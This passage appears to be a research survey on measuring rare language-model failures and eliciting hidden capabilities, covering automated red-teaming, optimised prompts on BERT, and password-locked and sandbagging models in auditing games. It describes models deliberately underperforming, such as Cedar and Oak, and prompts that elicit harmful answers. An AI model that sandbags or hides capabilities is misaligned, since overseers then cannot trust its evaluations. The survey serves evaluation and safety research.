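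Search still has a theoretical weakness that extrapolation avoids. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input and estimate the output's probability as zero, although it is easy to estimate by treating the code as random. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argued that examining a model's internals is more promising for such problems than studying only its inputs and outputs.

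The newer *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises both approaches. Searches often find no working input for the rarest targets. Combining parts of vectors tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The paper instead breaks a rare event into less rare steps. If a tenth of prompts reach a first score level, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on, then one in a million reach the sixth. Researchers can estimate each tenth from a modest sample.

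### Drawing unusual responses to ordinary prompts

For a deployed model, nobody can compute p(x), the probability that a user will send a particular message x. Researchers can avoid needing it by sampling real users' prompts directly and applying importance sampling only to the responses. For each prompt, they draw responses from a second model that shows the behaviour more often, and weight each response y by p(y|x)/q(y|x), where p is the original model's probability and q is the second model's. Both can be computed by running the models. The weighted responses give an estimate of r(x), the probability of the behaviour on that prompt, and averaging these estimates over the sampled prompts gives an estimate of R, the overall rate.

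*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared this method with sampling 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt on a set of harmful requests. For most prompts, 1,000 weighted responses gave about the same estimate. The method is harder to use for long responses, because each response's weight is a product over its tokens. If one model gives every token a probability 5% higher than the other model does, its probability for a 200-token response is about 17,000 times higher.

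*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a second model. The method starts many responses from the original model and regularly shifts sampling towards unfinished ones that seem to be heading for the behaviour, judging by the model's internal activity. In methods of this type, a promising partial response that represents 1% of the probability might be split into four copies that represent 0.25% each, so the total probability doesn't change.

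It is hard to predict which behaviours such methods can handle. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a method called Steering always reached the required hit rate for em dashes and never did for mentions of goblins. Both groups included behaviours with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in 100, so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

### Extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues start from the observation that a prompt with no failures in a test can still have a small elicitation probability, and that these probabilities follow a pattern. They measure r(x) for each prompt in a sample and look at the highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

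log(−log Q(n)) = c − k · log n

for some constants c and k. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in the sample and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and under the formula, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in n. One prompt in 10,000 should reach 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^(−1.69), or 2%. A sample of 1,000 prompts would give a forecast for a deployment a hundred times as large.

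The forecasts also cover the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single response. This chance can be high even if no prompt is especially likely to produce a failure. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. For each request, the researchers measured the probability that the target, one of several Claude models, would give a particular harmful answer. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts,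 the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to the whole sample did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method.

A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, when no system prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

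The method depends on the highest values in the sample already following the same trend as the worst prompts. In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 messages has only about a 10% chance of containing a made-up source, so the top ten values would probably all come from other messages, and the forecast would be about those. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the sample, though they note that attackers adapt and that users bring models into new settings. Their largest test covered three orders of magnitude, so they have not checked whether the method can extrapolate from thousands of prompts to billions.

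### The propensity bound

An investigator model that learns from a score has trouble with rare behaviours, because nearly every response scores zero whatever the prompt. Transluce's *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) introduced the propensity bound (PRBO) to give the investigator a more gradual reward. The method draws responses from a proposal model q(y|x), chosen to show the behaviour more readily than the target. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which reuses the bound, describes the reward as having two terms, a judge's score S(x,y) and a correction for how likely the response is under the target relative to the proposal.

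In its simplest form, a bound with these terms follows in two steps:

log [average of exp S(x,y) over y from p(y|x)]

= log [average of exp S(x,y) · p(y|x)/q(y|x) over y from q(y|x)]

≥ average of [S(x,y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)] over y from q(y|x)

The equality is importance sampling. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).

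The first line combines how often the target shows the behaviour with how strongly it does so. Transluce's profile on *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown introduces employers, therefore describes a lower bound on "how often and how much" responses satisfy a written description. If S is 0 for a full match and extremely negative for anything else, exp S is 1 or nearly 0, and the first line becomes the logarithm of r(x).

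If the target shows the behaviour in 1% of its responses to a prompt, and the proposal model produces exactly those responses in the same proportions, p/q is 0.01 for each and the bound is 1%. If the proposal model leaves out half of them by probability, p/q is 0.005 for the rest and the bound falls to 0.5%, which is still valid but half the true rate. Uneven weights also lower the bound. If every sampled response shows the behaviour, and half have a weight of 0.1 and half a weight of 0.001, importance sampling gives about 5% and the bound gives 1%. A single huge weight therefore distorts the bound less than it distorts an importance sampling estimate, but the bound is systematically too low.

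When training an investigator, a low bound is less of a problem than one that doesn't change as the prompt improves. A change to the prompt that raises r(x) from one in 100 million to one in a million would almost never show up in 100 ordinary responses, but the bound can rise by a factor of 100. Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. These investigators found previously unknown failures, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

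The bound applies to the prompts the investigator writes. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce says that such methods find situations that might elicit a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in real use. She suggests measuring the behaviour on real user data where available, or building realistic simulated users to compare models.

### From single prompts to kinds of prompts

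In *WeirdChat*, a later work from Transluce, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched for single messages that produced unexpected behaviour in six models with published weights. They grouped similar messages into more than 1,300 patterns, then sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern produced its behaviour. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. One pattern led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer in Russian when asked in English about sacrificing one person to save others.

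The new responses guard against prompts that the search kept because of a lucky success. The judge was less independent, since Gemma 4 31B scored all the transcripts and was also one of the six models under study. An early version of the scoring rules counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. The researchers revised the rules until the judge's labels consistently matched those of human reviewers.

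A rate for a pattern still applies only when users send messages of that kind. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search directly for categories of user queries that lead a model to violate the description of its intended character and are general enough to appear in real use.

A developer with access to user messages can measure how often a category of message occurs, but in practice cannot do this for a single optimised prompt. If one message in 2,000 falls into the category and the model fails on 30% of these, failures in that category occur on 0.015% of all messages, or 15,000 times in 100 million uses. The developer can estimate the category's frequency by classifying a random sample of user messages, without running the target model. The failure rate within the category has to be measured on messages that users actually sent, because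 examples generated by a search may be unusually effective at causing failures. Multiplying the two gives an estimated lower bound on the overall failure rate, since failures in other categories can only add to it.

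## What a successful or failed search shows about the model

Suppose a search finds a prompt that makes a model name the right birthplace for 400 out of 1,000 minor painters. The model may have learned those birthplaces in training, and the prompt only brought them out. The prompt may instead have supplied the answers, for example by pushing the model towards "Paris", where many painters were born. Or the search may have exploited a flaw in the scorer, such as accepting a list of twenty cities that includes the right one. The success is evidence of the model's knowledge only in the first case.

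These explanations predict different results. If the prompt supplied the answers, the same search should succeed on a model that never learned them. If the search exploited the scorer, the success should disappear under a different scoring method. If the model had learned the birthplaces, plainly worded questions should bring out many of them too.

### How much information a prompt can carry

A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Twenty tokens can carry up to

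20 · log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits

A prompt that can hold 312 bits has room for the answers to 312 yes-or-no questions, or to 156 questions with four options each. A search that scores its prompts on 100 true-or-false statements could therefore, in principle, encode the whole answer key in the prompt. The 312 bits are an upper limit, because the model would also have to decode the key.

A successful search may find a prompt that supplies the answer itself, especially when the search has a single target. A senator's name is only a few tokens long, so a 20-token prompt that makes a model produce it could spell it out several times. A 20-token prompt can't hold 1,000 birthplaces, but it can hold a rule that gets many of them right, such as always answering "Paris".

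The number of prompts that researchers try also limits how much information a search can pass from the scores into the prompt. Choosing the best of N prompts written in advance passes on at most log₂ N bits, so a person who tries 32 wordings and keeps the best passes on at most 5 bits, though the wordings could already contain the answers. A gradient search that picks among 100 words at each of 1,000 steps can pass on so much that the length of the prompt becomes the only real limit.

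### Factual recall in BERT

The best-studied case is factual recall in BERT, which was first tested with hand-written prompts. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues published the LAMA benchmark to measure how many facts a language model learns in training. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Dante, place of birth, and Florence. For each relation, a person wrote a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model gets the fact right if its most probable word for the blank is the expected answer. Petroni and colleagues treated the score as a lower bound on how much the model had learned, since better wording might produce more correct answers.

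Other researchers then looked for better wording. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues collected alternative sentences by text mining and paraphrasing, and selected those that worked best on a separate set of facts. Their collection is called LPAQA. AutoPrompt searched for tokens instead, and OptiPrompt trained continuous vectors. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared all of these on 34,039 LAMA facts in 41 relations. The scores are percentages of facts that BERT got right:

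| Prompts | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All facts | Without helpful names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 1.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Hand-written | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| LPAQA | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt, 5 vectors | 49.6 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 47.6 | 37.5 |
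| OptiPrompt, 10 vectors | 60.7 | 53.2 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 37.9 |
| OptiPrompt, starting from the hand-written prompt | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 | 38.4 |

The one-to-one relations link countries with their capitals. Place of birth is an example of a many-to-one relation, and sharing a border is an example of a many-to-many relation. The last column leaves out facts that can be guessed from the subject's name. AutoPrompt's 42.2% is slightly below the 43% its inventors reported, probably because the two teams used different lists of permitted answers.

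If all these scores were lower bounds, BERT would have learned at least 48.6% of the facts, and the hand-written prompts would have missed more than a third of those. Some hand-written prompts were bad. The citizenship prompt was "Jens Evensen is ___ citizen", which BERT completed with "Danish". LAMA's correct answers were country names, so this prompt scored 0%. LPAQA's grammatical prompt, "is a citizen of ___", scored 41.5%, which was most of the improvement achieved by AutoPrompt (45.8%) and OptiPrompt (47.1%).

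On other relations, the optimised prompts scored higher because they led BERT to guess common answers. BERT completed "Snowdon is located in ___" with "Wales", which is true, but LAMA marked it wrong because the expected answer was a continent. With the AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt prompts, BERT answered "Antarctica". Antarctica is the correct answer to 72% of the test's continent questions, so it is a good guess. OptiPrompt scored 86.3% on these questions, and the hand-written prompt scored 25.4%.

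### Prompts for a model that has learned nothing

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt learned from Wikidata facts that did not appear in LAMA. Zhong and colleagues showed that a collection of such facts can help predict LAMA's answers, even though a single fact, such as Dante's birthplace, should not help anyone guess John Donne's. Researchers had assumed that the collection would not help either. A rule that gave the most common answer among the training facts got 17.3% of LAMA right without any language model. A naive Bayes classifier that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. For questions about what an organisation belongs to, the classifier raised accuracy from 2.2% to 59.6%, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA.

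Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts can exploit patterns in the facts used to train them. They replaced BERT's learned weights with random numbers and optimised prompts for the resulting network. This network had learned nothing, so every correct answer had to come from the prompts' training facts. AutoPrompt scored 0%, but OptiPrompt scored 19.9%, mostly by making the network give the most common answer. With the trained BERT, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% on the same facts, a slightly smaller set than the full one. Three other models gave similar results, with 16.9% to 19.6% for the random versions and 44.6% to 52.7% for the trained ones.

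BERT may know some of the facts that the random network also got right, for example that a certain French writer's native language is French. The 30.9% left after subtracting the random network's 19.9% from BERT's 50.8% would wrongly exclude these facts. The control can also miss answers that a prompt supplies, because a prompt can exploit what a trained model has learned. AutoPrompt got no correct answers from the random network, yet on BERT its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them placed the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated" after a person's name, and BERT then gave everyone's position as "bishop". AutoPrompt's ban on proper nouns and known answers did not prevent this.

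The result with the random network shows that an optimised prompt can supply answers itself, but it doesn't show how many of BERT's answers came from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues ran a second control in which they randomised only the embeddings, and this one was easier to exploit. AutoPrompt scored 57.5% on continents there, and every correct answer was "Antarctica".

Zhong and colleagues also divided the facts by difficulty. They called a fact easy if the naive Bayes classifier predicted it correctly, or if either of the randomised versions of BERT did so after training on the facts used to train the prompts. They called the remaining facts hard.

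| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Based on the scores for each relation, about four fifths of the correct answers that AutoPrompt gained over the hand-written prompts were on easy facts. Citizenship alone, for which the hand-written prompt is ungrammatical, accounts for about two fifths of the net gain on hard facts. There is therefore little evidence that AutoPrompt found knowledge that a careful writer would have missed. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is stronger evidence, but not proof, since "hard" means only that three simple models failed to guess the answer. BERT does contain some of the easy facts, since the hand-written prompts got 41.5% of them right without being fitted to any training facts.

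*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by looking at which answers a prompt favours with its subject left blank. The closer these answers were to the distribution of correct answers in the test, the better the prompt scored. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) adds that some reworded prompts may work better because they resemble sentences in the model's training text, in which case the improvement would reflect something the model had learned.

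Few researchers would now study factual recall by searching for better prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), a study of machine-generated prompts, describes this search as somewhat obsolete because newer models respond well to ordinary language. Recent work on measuring knowledge has to deal instead with the possibility that a model encodes the answer but withholds it.

### Unreadable prompts that imitate readable ones

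BERT's optimised prompts differed from the hand-written ones both in their words and in the answers they produced. To isolate the effect of the words, researchers need an unreadable prompt that produces the same responses as a readable one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for such prompts. Given a readable prompt p\*, they looked for a prompt p that minimises

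KL(p\*‖p) = average of [log P(d|p\*) − log P(d|p)] over responses d to p\*

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the responses to the two prompts. The first term does not depend on p, so the search only has to maximise the average of log P(d|p), which means finding the prompt that makes the observed responses most probable.

The researchers took 100 instructions, collected 100 responses to each from the open model Vicuna-7B, and ran greedy coordinate gradient. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. When they showed GPT-4 the responses and asked it to guess the prompt, it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. For a response of 100 tokens, and assuming natural logarithms, the original prompt makes each token on average about 4% more probable than the unreadable prompt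 does, and about 21% more probable than GPT-4's version does. GPT-4's guess was readable but less accurate, because it dropped the word "two" and added a garden.

The unreadable prompts still contain some recognisable words, such as "aerate soil" and "ways" in this one. The search result beat GPT-4's guess on 92 of the 100 instructions when the search started from that guess, but on only 54 when it started from arbitrary tokens. Adding a fluency penalty made the prompts easier to read but less faithful to the original.

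Melamed and colleagues tested whether the strange tokens affected the model's responses or were only padding. They replaced tokens near the start of each prompt, one at a time, with a placeholder for an unknown word. This generally changed the responses more for the unreadable prompts than for the readable ones, so most of the strange tokens affected the responses.

A 2025 follow-up by three of the same researchers complicates this. Melamed and colleagues deleted tokens instead of replacing them, and found that one token usually mattered far more than the rest. It was often the punctuation mark at the end, in readable and unreadable prompts alike. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", deleting the full stop caused a divergence of 14.8, compared with 7.7 for "Tom". The optimised version began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". Deleting its full stop caused a divergence of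 16.2, compared with only 2.8 for "Bee", the next most important token. Both studies can be right if most of the strange tokens have an effect that is small but rarely zero.

### What happens inside the model

The follow-up also looked at how models process these prompts, using 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model trained on children's stories. The unreadable prompts relied on rarer tokens, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have had less training on rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal to follow.

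Next, they recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of each prompt. They picked the few numbers whose averages differed most between unreadable and readable prompts and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier separated the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, but the same method performed close to chance at separating readable prompts from random tokens. The classifier must therefore have detected something more specific than a lack of grammar.

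A classifier can detect a difference that has no effect on the model's responses. To test whether this difference had an effect, the researchers set the numbers that distinguished unreadable prompts from readable ones to zero and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. They expected the predictions for unreadable prompts to change more. In most layers, the predictions changed by a similar amount for both kinds of prompt, and by more than when randomly chosen numbers were set to zero. The model therefore depends on these features about as much for readable prompts as for unreadable ones, so they are not a separate mechanism used only for unreadable prompts.

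The researchers also used the model's final step to convert the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In chat models, the predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again at the end. The agreement at the end was expected, because the search selected prompts for matching responses and they discarded those that matched poorly. The divergence in the middle is more informative because it suggests that a model can reach the same response by partly different routes.

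This limits what a researcher can learn from an unreadable prompt. If such a prompt makes a model abandon a correct answer, it proves that the model can do so, but the model's activations on that prompt may reflect a different process from the one behind sycophancy in ordinary conversations. These experiments are a favourable case because every unreadable prompt has a readable counterpart, whereas a prompt found by searching for an unwanted behaviour may have none. Before drawing conclusions about ordinary use, researchers should look for readable messages that produce the same behaviour and repeat the analysis on those.

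### When no prompt works

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not. This definition makes it very hard to show that a model lacks a capability. If a model performs well only after a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences to try.

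Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (training the model further).

Fine-tuning the locked models on correct answers worked well. When the answers were long, as in coding and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers was less effective. The locked models then outperformed the weaker model, but often fell far short of their own performance with the password.

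When the researchers had no demonstrations, they rewarded the model for correct answers instead. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in finding mistakes in code, but did much worse in mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it produced few correct solutions to reward. Searches for rare behaviours have the same problem when nearly every prompt scores zero.

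Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new capability instead of revealing one it already had. One demonstration is unlikely to do this, since a single solved problem can hardly teach a model to program, and in these experiments the password proves that the capability was already there. For a model with no known password, a rise in performance after thousands of examples would be much harder to interpret. Users who can only send messages can't fine-tune the model, so they may never see the capabilities that fine-tuning reveals.

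These experiments don't compare fine-tuning fairly with prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are a poor fit for testing prompts, because they made no special effort to train the models to resist prompting. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test, a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately performed below their ability), and the other team had to identify which ones did.

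One of the two models, called Cedar, had 70 billion parameters and was trained to imitate a model with 8 billion. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8, but when given its password it gave the correct answer, 11. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer security puzzles. It regained its full ability when its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. An auditor could reword Oak's instructions thousands of times without changing the indentation.

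The auditors first relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying prompts, and they classified only one of the five models correctly. Their prompts raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 8 percentage points, so they rightly suspected it. But they also suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. In a second phase, they could also train the models, and they identified Cedar as a sandbagger after training on a single demonstration greatly improved its performance. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train on the security puzzles. Later analysis showed that one correct demonstration of the right task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models.

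Training sometimes improved the honest models too, including one that was not concealing any ability on a set of difficult science questions, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. As with the randomised BERT, auditors need to know how much the same procedure achieves on a model without the hidden capability.

Taylor and colleagues also found that training on demonstrations from tasks where a model performed normally did not restore its performance on tasks where it was sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that demonstrations in one locked subject often unlocked other subjects, but demonstrations in a subject that had never been locked did little. An auditor who doesn't know where a model is sandbagging may therefore have to train on every task in turn.

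Some newer methods change a model's activations but not its weights. Hofstätter and colleagues reported in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that fine-tuning recovers hidden capabilities, while adding a fixed vector to the activations does not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that sets the activations, along one direction, to the value they have when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

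Accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level as the value approached the honest one, and recovered only after the value crossed a threshold. If prompts act on the model in the same way, a search that looks for small improvements in accuracy would find none until it was almost at the answer. The study did not test this, but it would help explain why searches miss hidden capabilities.

The method may also be useful for measuring knowledge that auditors can't safely or easily demonstrate. A direction found with school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding. However, the direction depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, so a method tuned to one cause could miss sandbagging with another cause. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*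 (2026) therefore tests both models instructed to sandbag and models trained to do so. It still treats supervised fine-tuning as a strong baseline.

In nearly all of this work, researchers planted the hidden capability themselves, and a planted capability may be easier to recover than one that arises by accident. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

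Testing a method on planted capabilities is still the best available way to judge how strongly a failed search counts against a hidden capability. Suppose a method detects 90% of planted capabilities and falsely reports a capability in 10% of models without one. A negative result then reduces the odds of a hidden capability to a ninth of their previous value, since 0.1/0.9 is one ninth. If the method detects only 20%, a negative result reduces the odds by only a ninth, since 0.8/0.9 is about 0.89. A report of a failed search is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the method's detection rate.

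### The same tests for hand-written prompts

Readable prompts can supply answers too. LAMA's sentence for a person's position was "[X] has the position of ___", and LPAQA's version added only the word "a" before the blank. A reader would not find the new sentence leading, but Zhong and colleagues found that the change raised the share of people whom BERT called a bishop from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share was 27.3%.

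A readable prompt also does not always work for the reason it seems to. Melamed and colleagues point to experiments on prompts with worked examples. Replacing the instructions with irrelevant text often made no difference to accuracy, and giving the examples random labels reduced it only slightly. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence in place of the instructions would show whether their content matters.

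A hand-written prompt can also make a model perform below its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. If a model fails a test written in the voice of a confused beginner, it may be matching its answer to the speaker. A researcher can control for this by asking the same question in a neutral voice.

Prompts that test for hallucination often include demands that can themselves lead the model to invent answers. Suppose a researcher asks for three papers by a chemist on a subject she never wrote about, and the model invents three titles. The request assumes that the papers exist and specifies how many to list, so the model may be complying rather than mistaking the titles for real ones. The researcher could instead ask whether the chemist wrote anything on the subject. If the model invents papers in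 60% of responses to the first question and 5% of responses to the second, most of the invention depends on the demand. Both rates describe real behaviour, and which one matters more depends on how users ask.

Tests of sycophancy have the same weakness. "You're wrong, please correct your answer" is an instruction as well as an objection, and a model trained to follow instructions may change its answer just to comply. "I don't think that's right" objects without giving an instruction. If the model changes its answer after the first message but not the second, the test using the first message has mostly measured instruction-following.

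## What each approach costs

Repeating a search as a control, on a network with random weights or on a model known to be honest, roughly doubles the computing. A team can run more checks with a method that uses fewer resources, but some methods save queries and others save researcher time. A set of prompts that takes a researcher a day to write may need only 200 queries to the target model. An automated search may run overnight unattended and send 50,000 queries.

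| Method | Main work for researchers | Use of the target model | Other computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | Writing prompts, reading responses | One or a few responses per prompt | Judging, if a model does it | Text |
| Rewriting loop | Collecting test questions with answers | Rounds × prompts × questions | A model that proposes edits | Text |
| Gradient search | Choosing a score that is hard to exploit | Steps × candidate tokens, plus a backward pass per step | Usually little | Weights |
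| Trained investigator | Choosing the reward and the training settings | Thousands of conversations or more | Training the investigator, judging | Text, or probabilities for some rewards |
| Auditor agent | Writing seed instructions | A few dozen messages per audit | The auditor and the judge | Text |

Money can replace most of these resources, but not access, since outsiders can't buy the weights of most closed models at any price.

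### Cost per finding

A simple formula combines these costs. Let F be the fixed cost of setting a method up, m the number of distinct findings it produces, c the cost of one attempt, and s the chance that an attempt produces a new finding. Each finding takes 1/s attempts on average, so

cost per distinct finding = F/m + c/s

Suppose researchers have a list of false claims and want one prompt for each that makes a model endorse it. The prices in this example are invented. A researcher paid $60 an hour needs five minutes to write a prompt, send it and read the response, so each attempt costs $5. If one attempt in ten works, each claim costs $50. Building and training an investigator model costs $3,000. After that, each attempt costs 10 cents, including the judge, and one in 50 works, so each claim costs another $5.

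For a single claim, the investigator costs $3,005 and hand-writing costs $50. For 200 claims, the investigator costs $20 per claim, including $15 of its fixed cost, while hand-writing still costs $50 per claim. The investigator has the lower total cost for 67 or more claims. Li and colleagues' investigators suit studies of many claims because one training run serves many behaviours.

The judge's mistakes raise the cost of each real finding. If a person has to read every response the judge flags, at $3 each, and half are false alarms, each real finding costs another $6. Repetition raises the cost even more, because an investigator that uses the same trick for all 200 claims has arguably produced only one finding for its $3,000.

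### Three kinds of method on the same tasks

Huang and colleagues compared hand-made tests with automated search more directly than most studies do. They grouped the methods by how each one uses the target model's responses.

Two methods use only prior knowledge, so they need no responses to write the test. One takes ready-made cases from existing benchmarks, and the other instructs Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write the user's messages. Following Li and colleagues, the offline method trains the same model to guess prompts from responses, using 140,000 conversations for each target. These conversations come from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and have no particular connection to the behaviour under study.

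The online method, EMBER, uses reinforcement learning, which means that it trains the small model on rewards for its own messages. For each test conversation, the model writes 32 candidate messages and a program scores what the target does with each. In its basic form, training then depends on

advantage = (r − μ)/σ

where r is the reward for one message, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all 32 rewards. Messages with a positive advantage become more likely. If 8 of the 32 succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 32 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. One version of EMBER writes a single message, and another writes two, with the target's reply in between. The second version needed a penalty for repetition, because it otherwise tended to send the same message twice.

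The first task, self-affirmation, is the test of false corrections described earlier, with 73 questions. These are the percentages of tests in which the target backed down:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark cases | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Instructed model | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Offline training | 23.3 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
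| EMBER, one message | 58.0 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 35.2 | 18.3 | 41.8 |
| EMBER, two messages | 35.6 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 43.8 | 20.6 | 38.7 |

The second task, inference memory, is the earlier test of whether the target follows a user's stated preference, with 20 conversations. In one failure, a user with a shellfish allergy asked for easy seafood dishes and the target suggested garlic butter shrimp. In another, more debatable failure, a user who disliked every shade of brown asked about cabinet colours and the target suggested soft beige.

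| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark cases | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Instructed model | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Offline training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EMBER, one message | 16.2 | 18.7 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 14.6 |
| EMBER, two messages | 25.0 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 19.3 |

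EMBER goes through the test set three times, so it needs about 7,000 conversations (73 · 32 · 3) with each target on the first task and 1,920 on the second. The offline method needs 140,000 conversations, but can use the same trained model for any task. The benchmark cases need one conversation each and no preparation with the target.

### Reading the success rates

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45% and 19% for online methods on these tasks. The 45% average is based on the better version of EMBER for each target. Using the same version for every target would have averaged 42% or 39%, depending on the version, and finding the better one each time would have meant training both, with about twice the queries. On inference memory, the two-message version was always better, so the 19% is that version's average.

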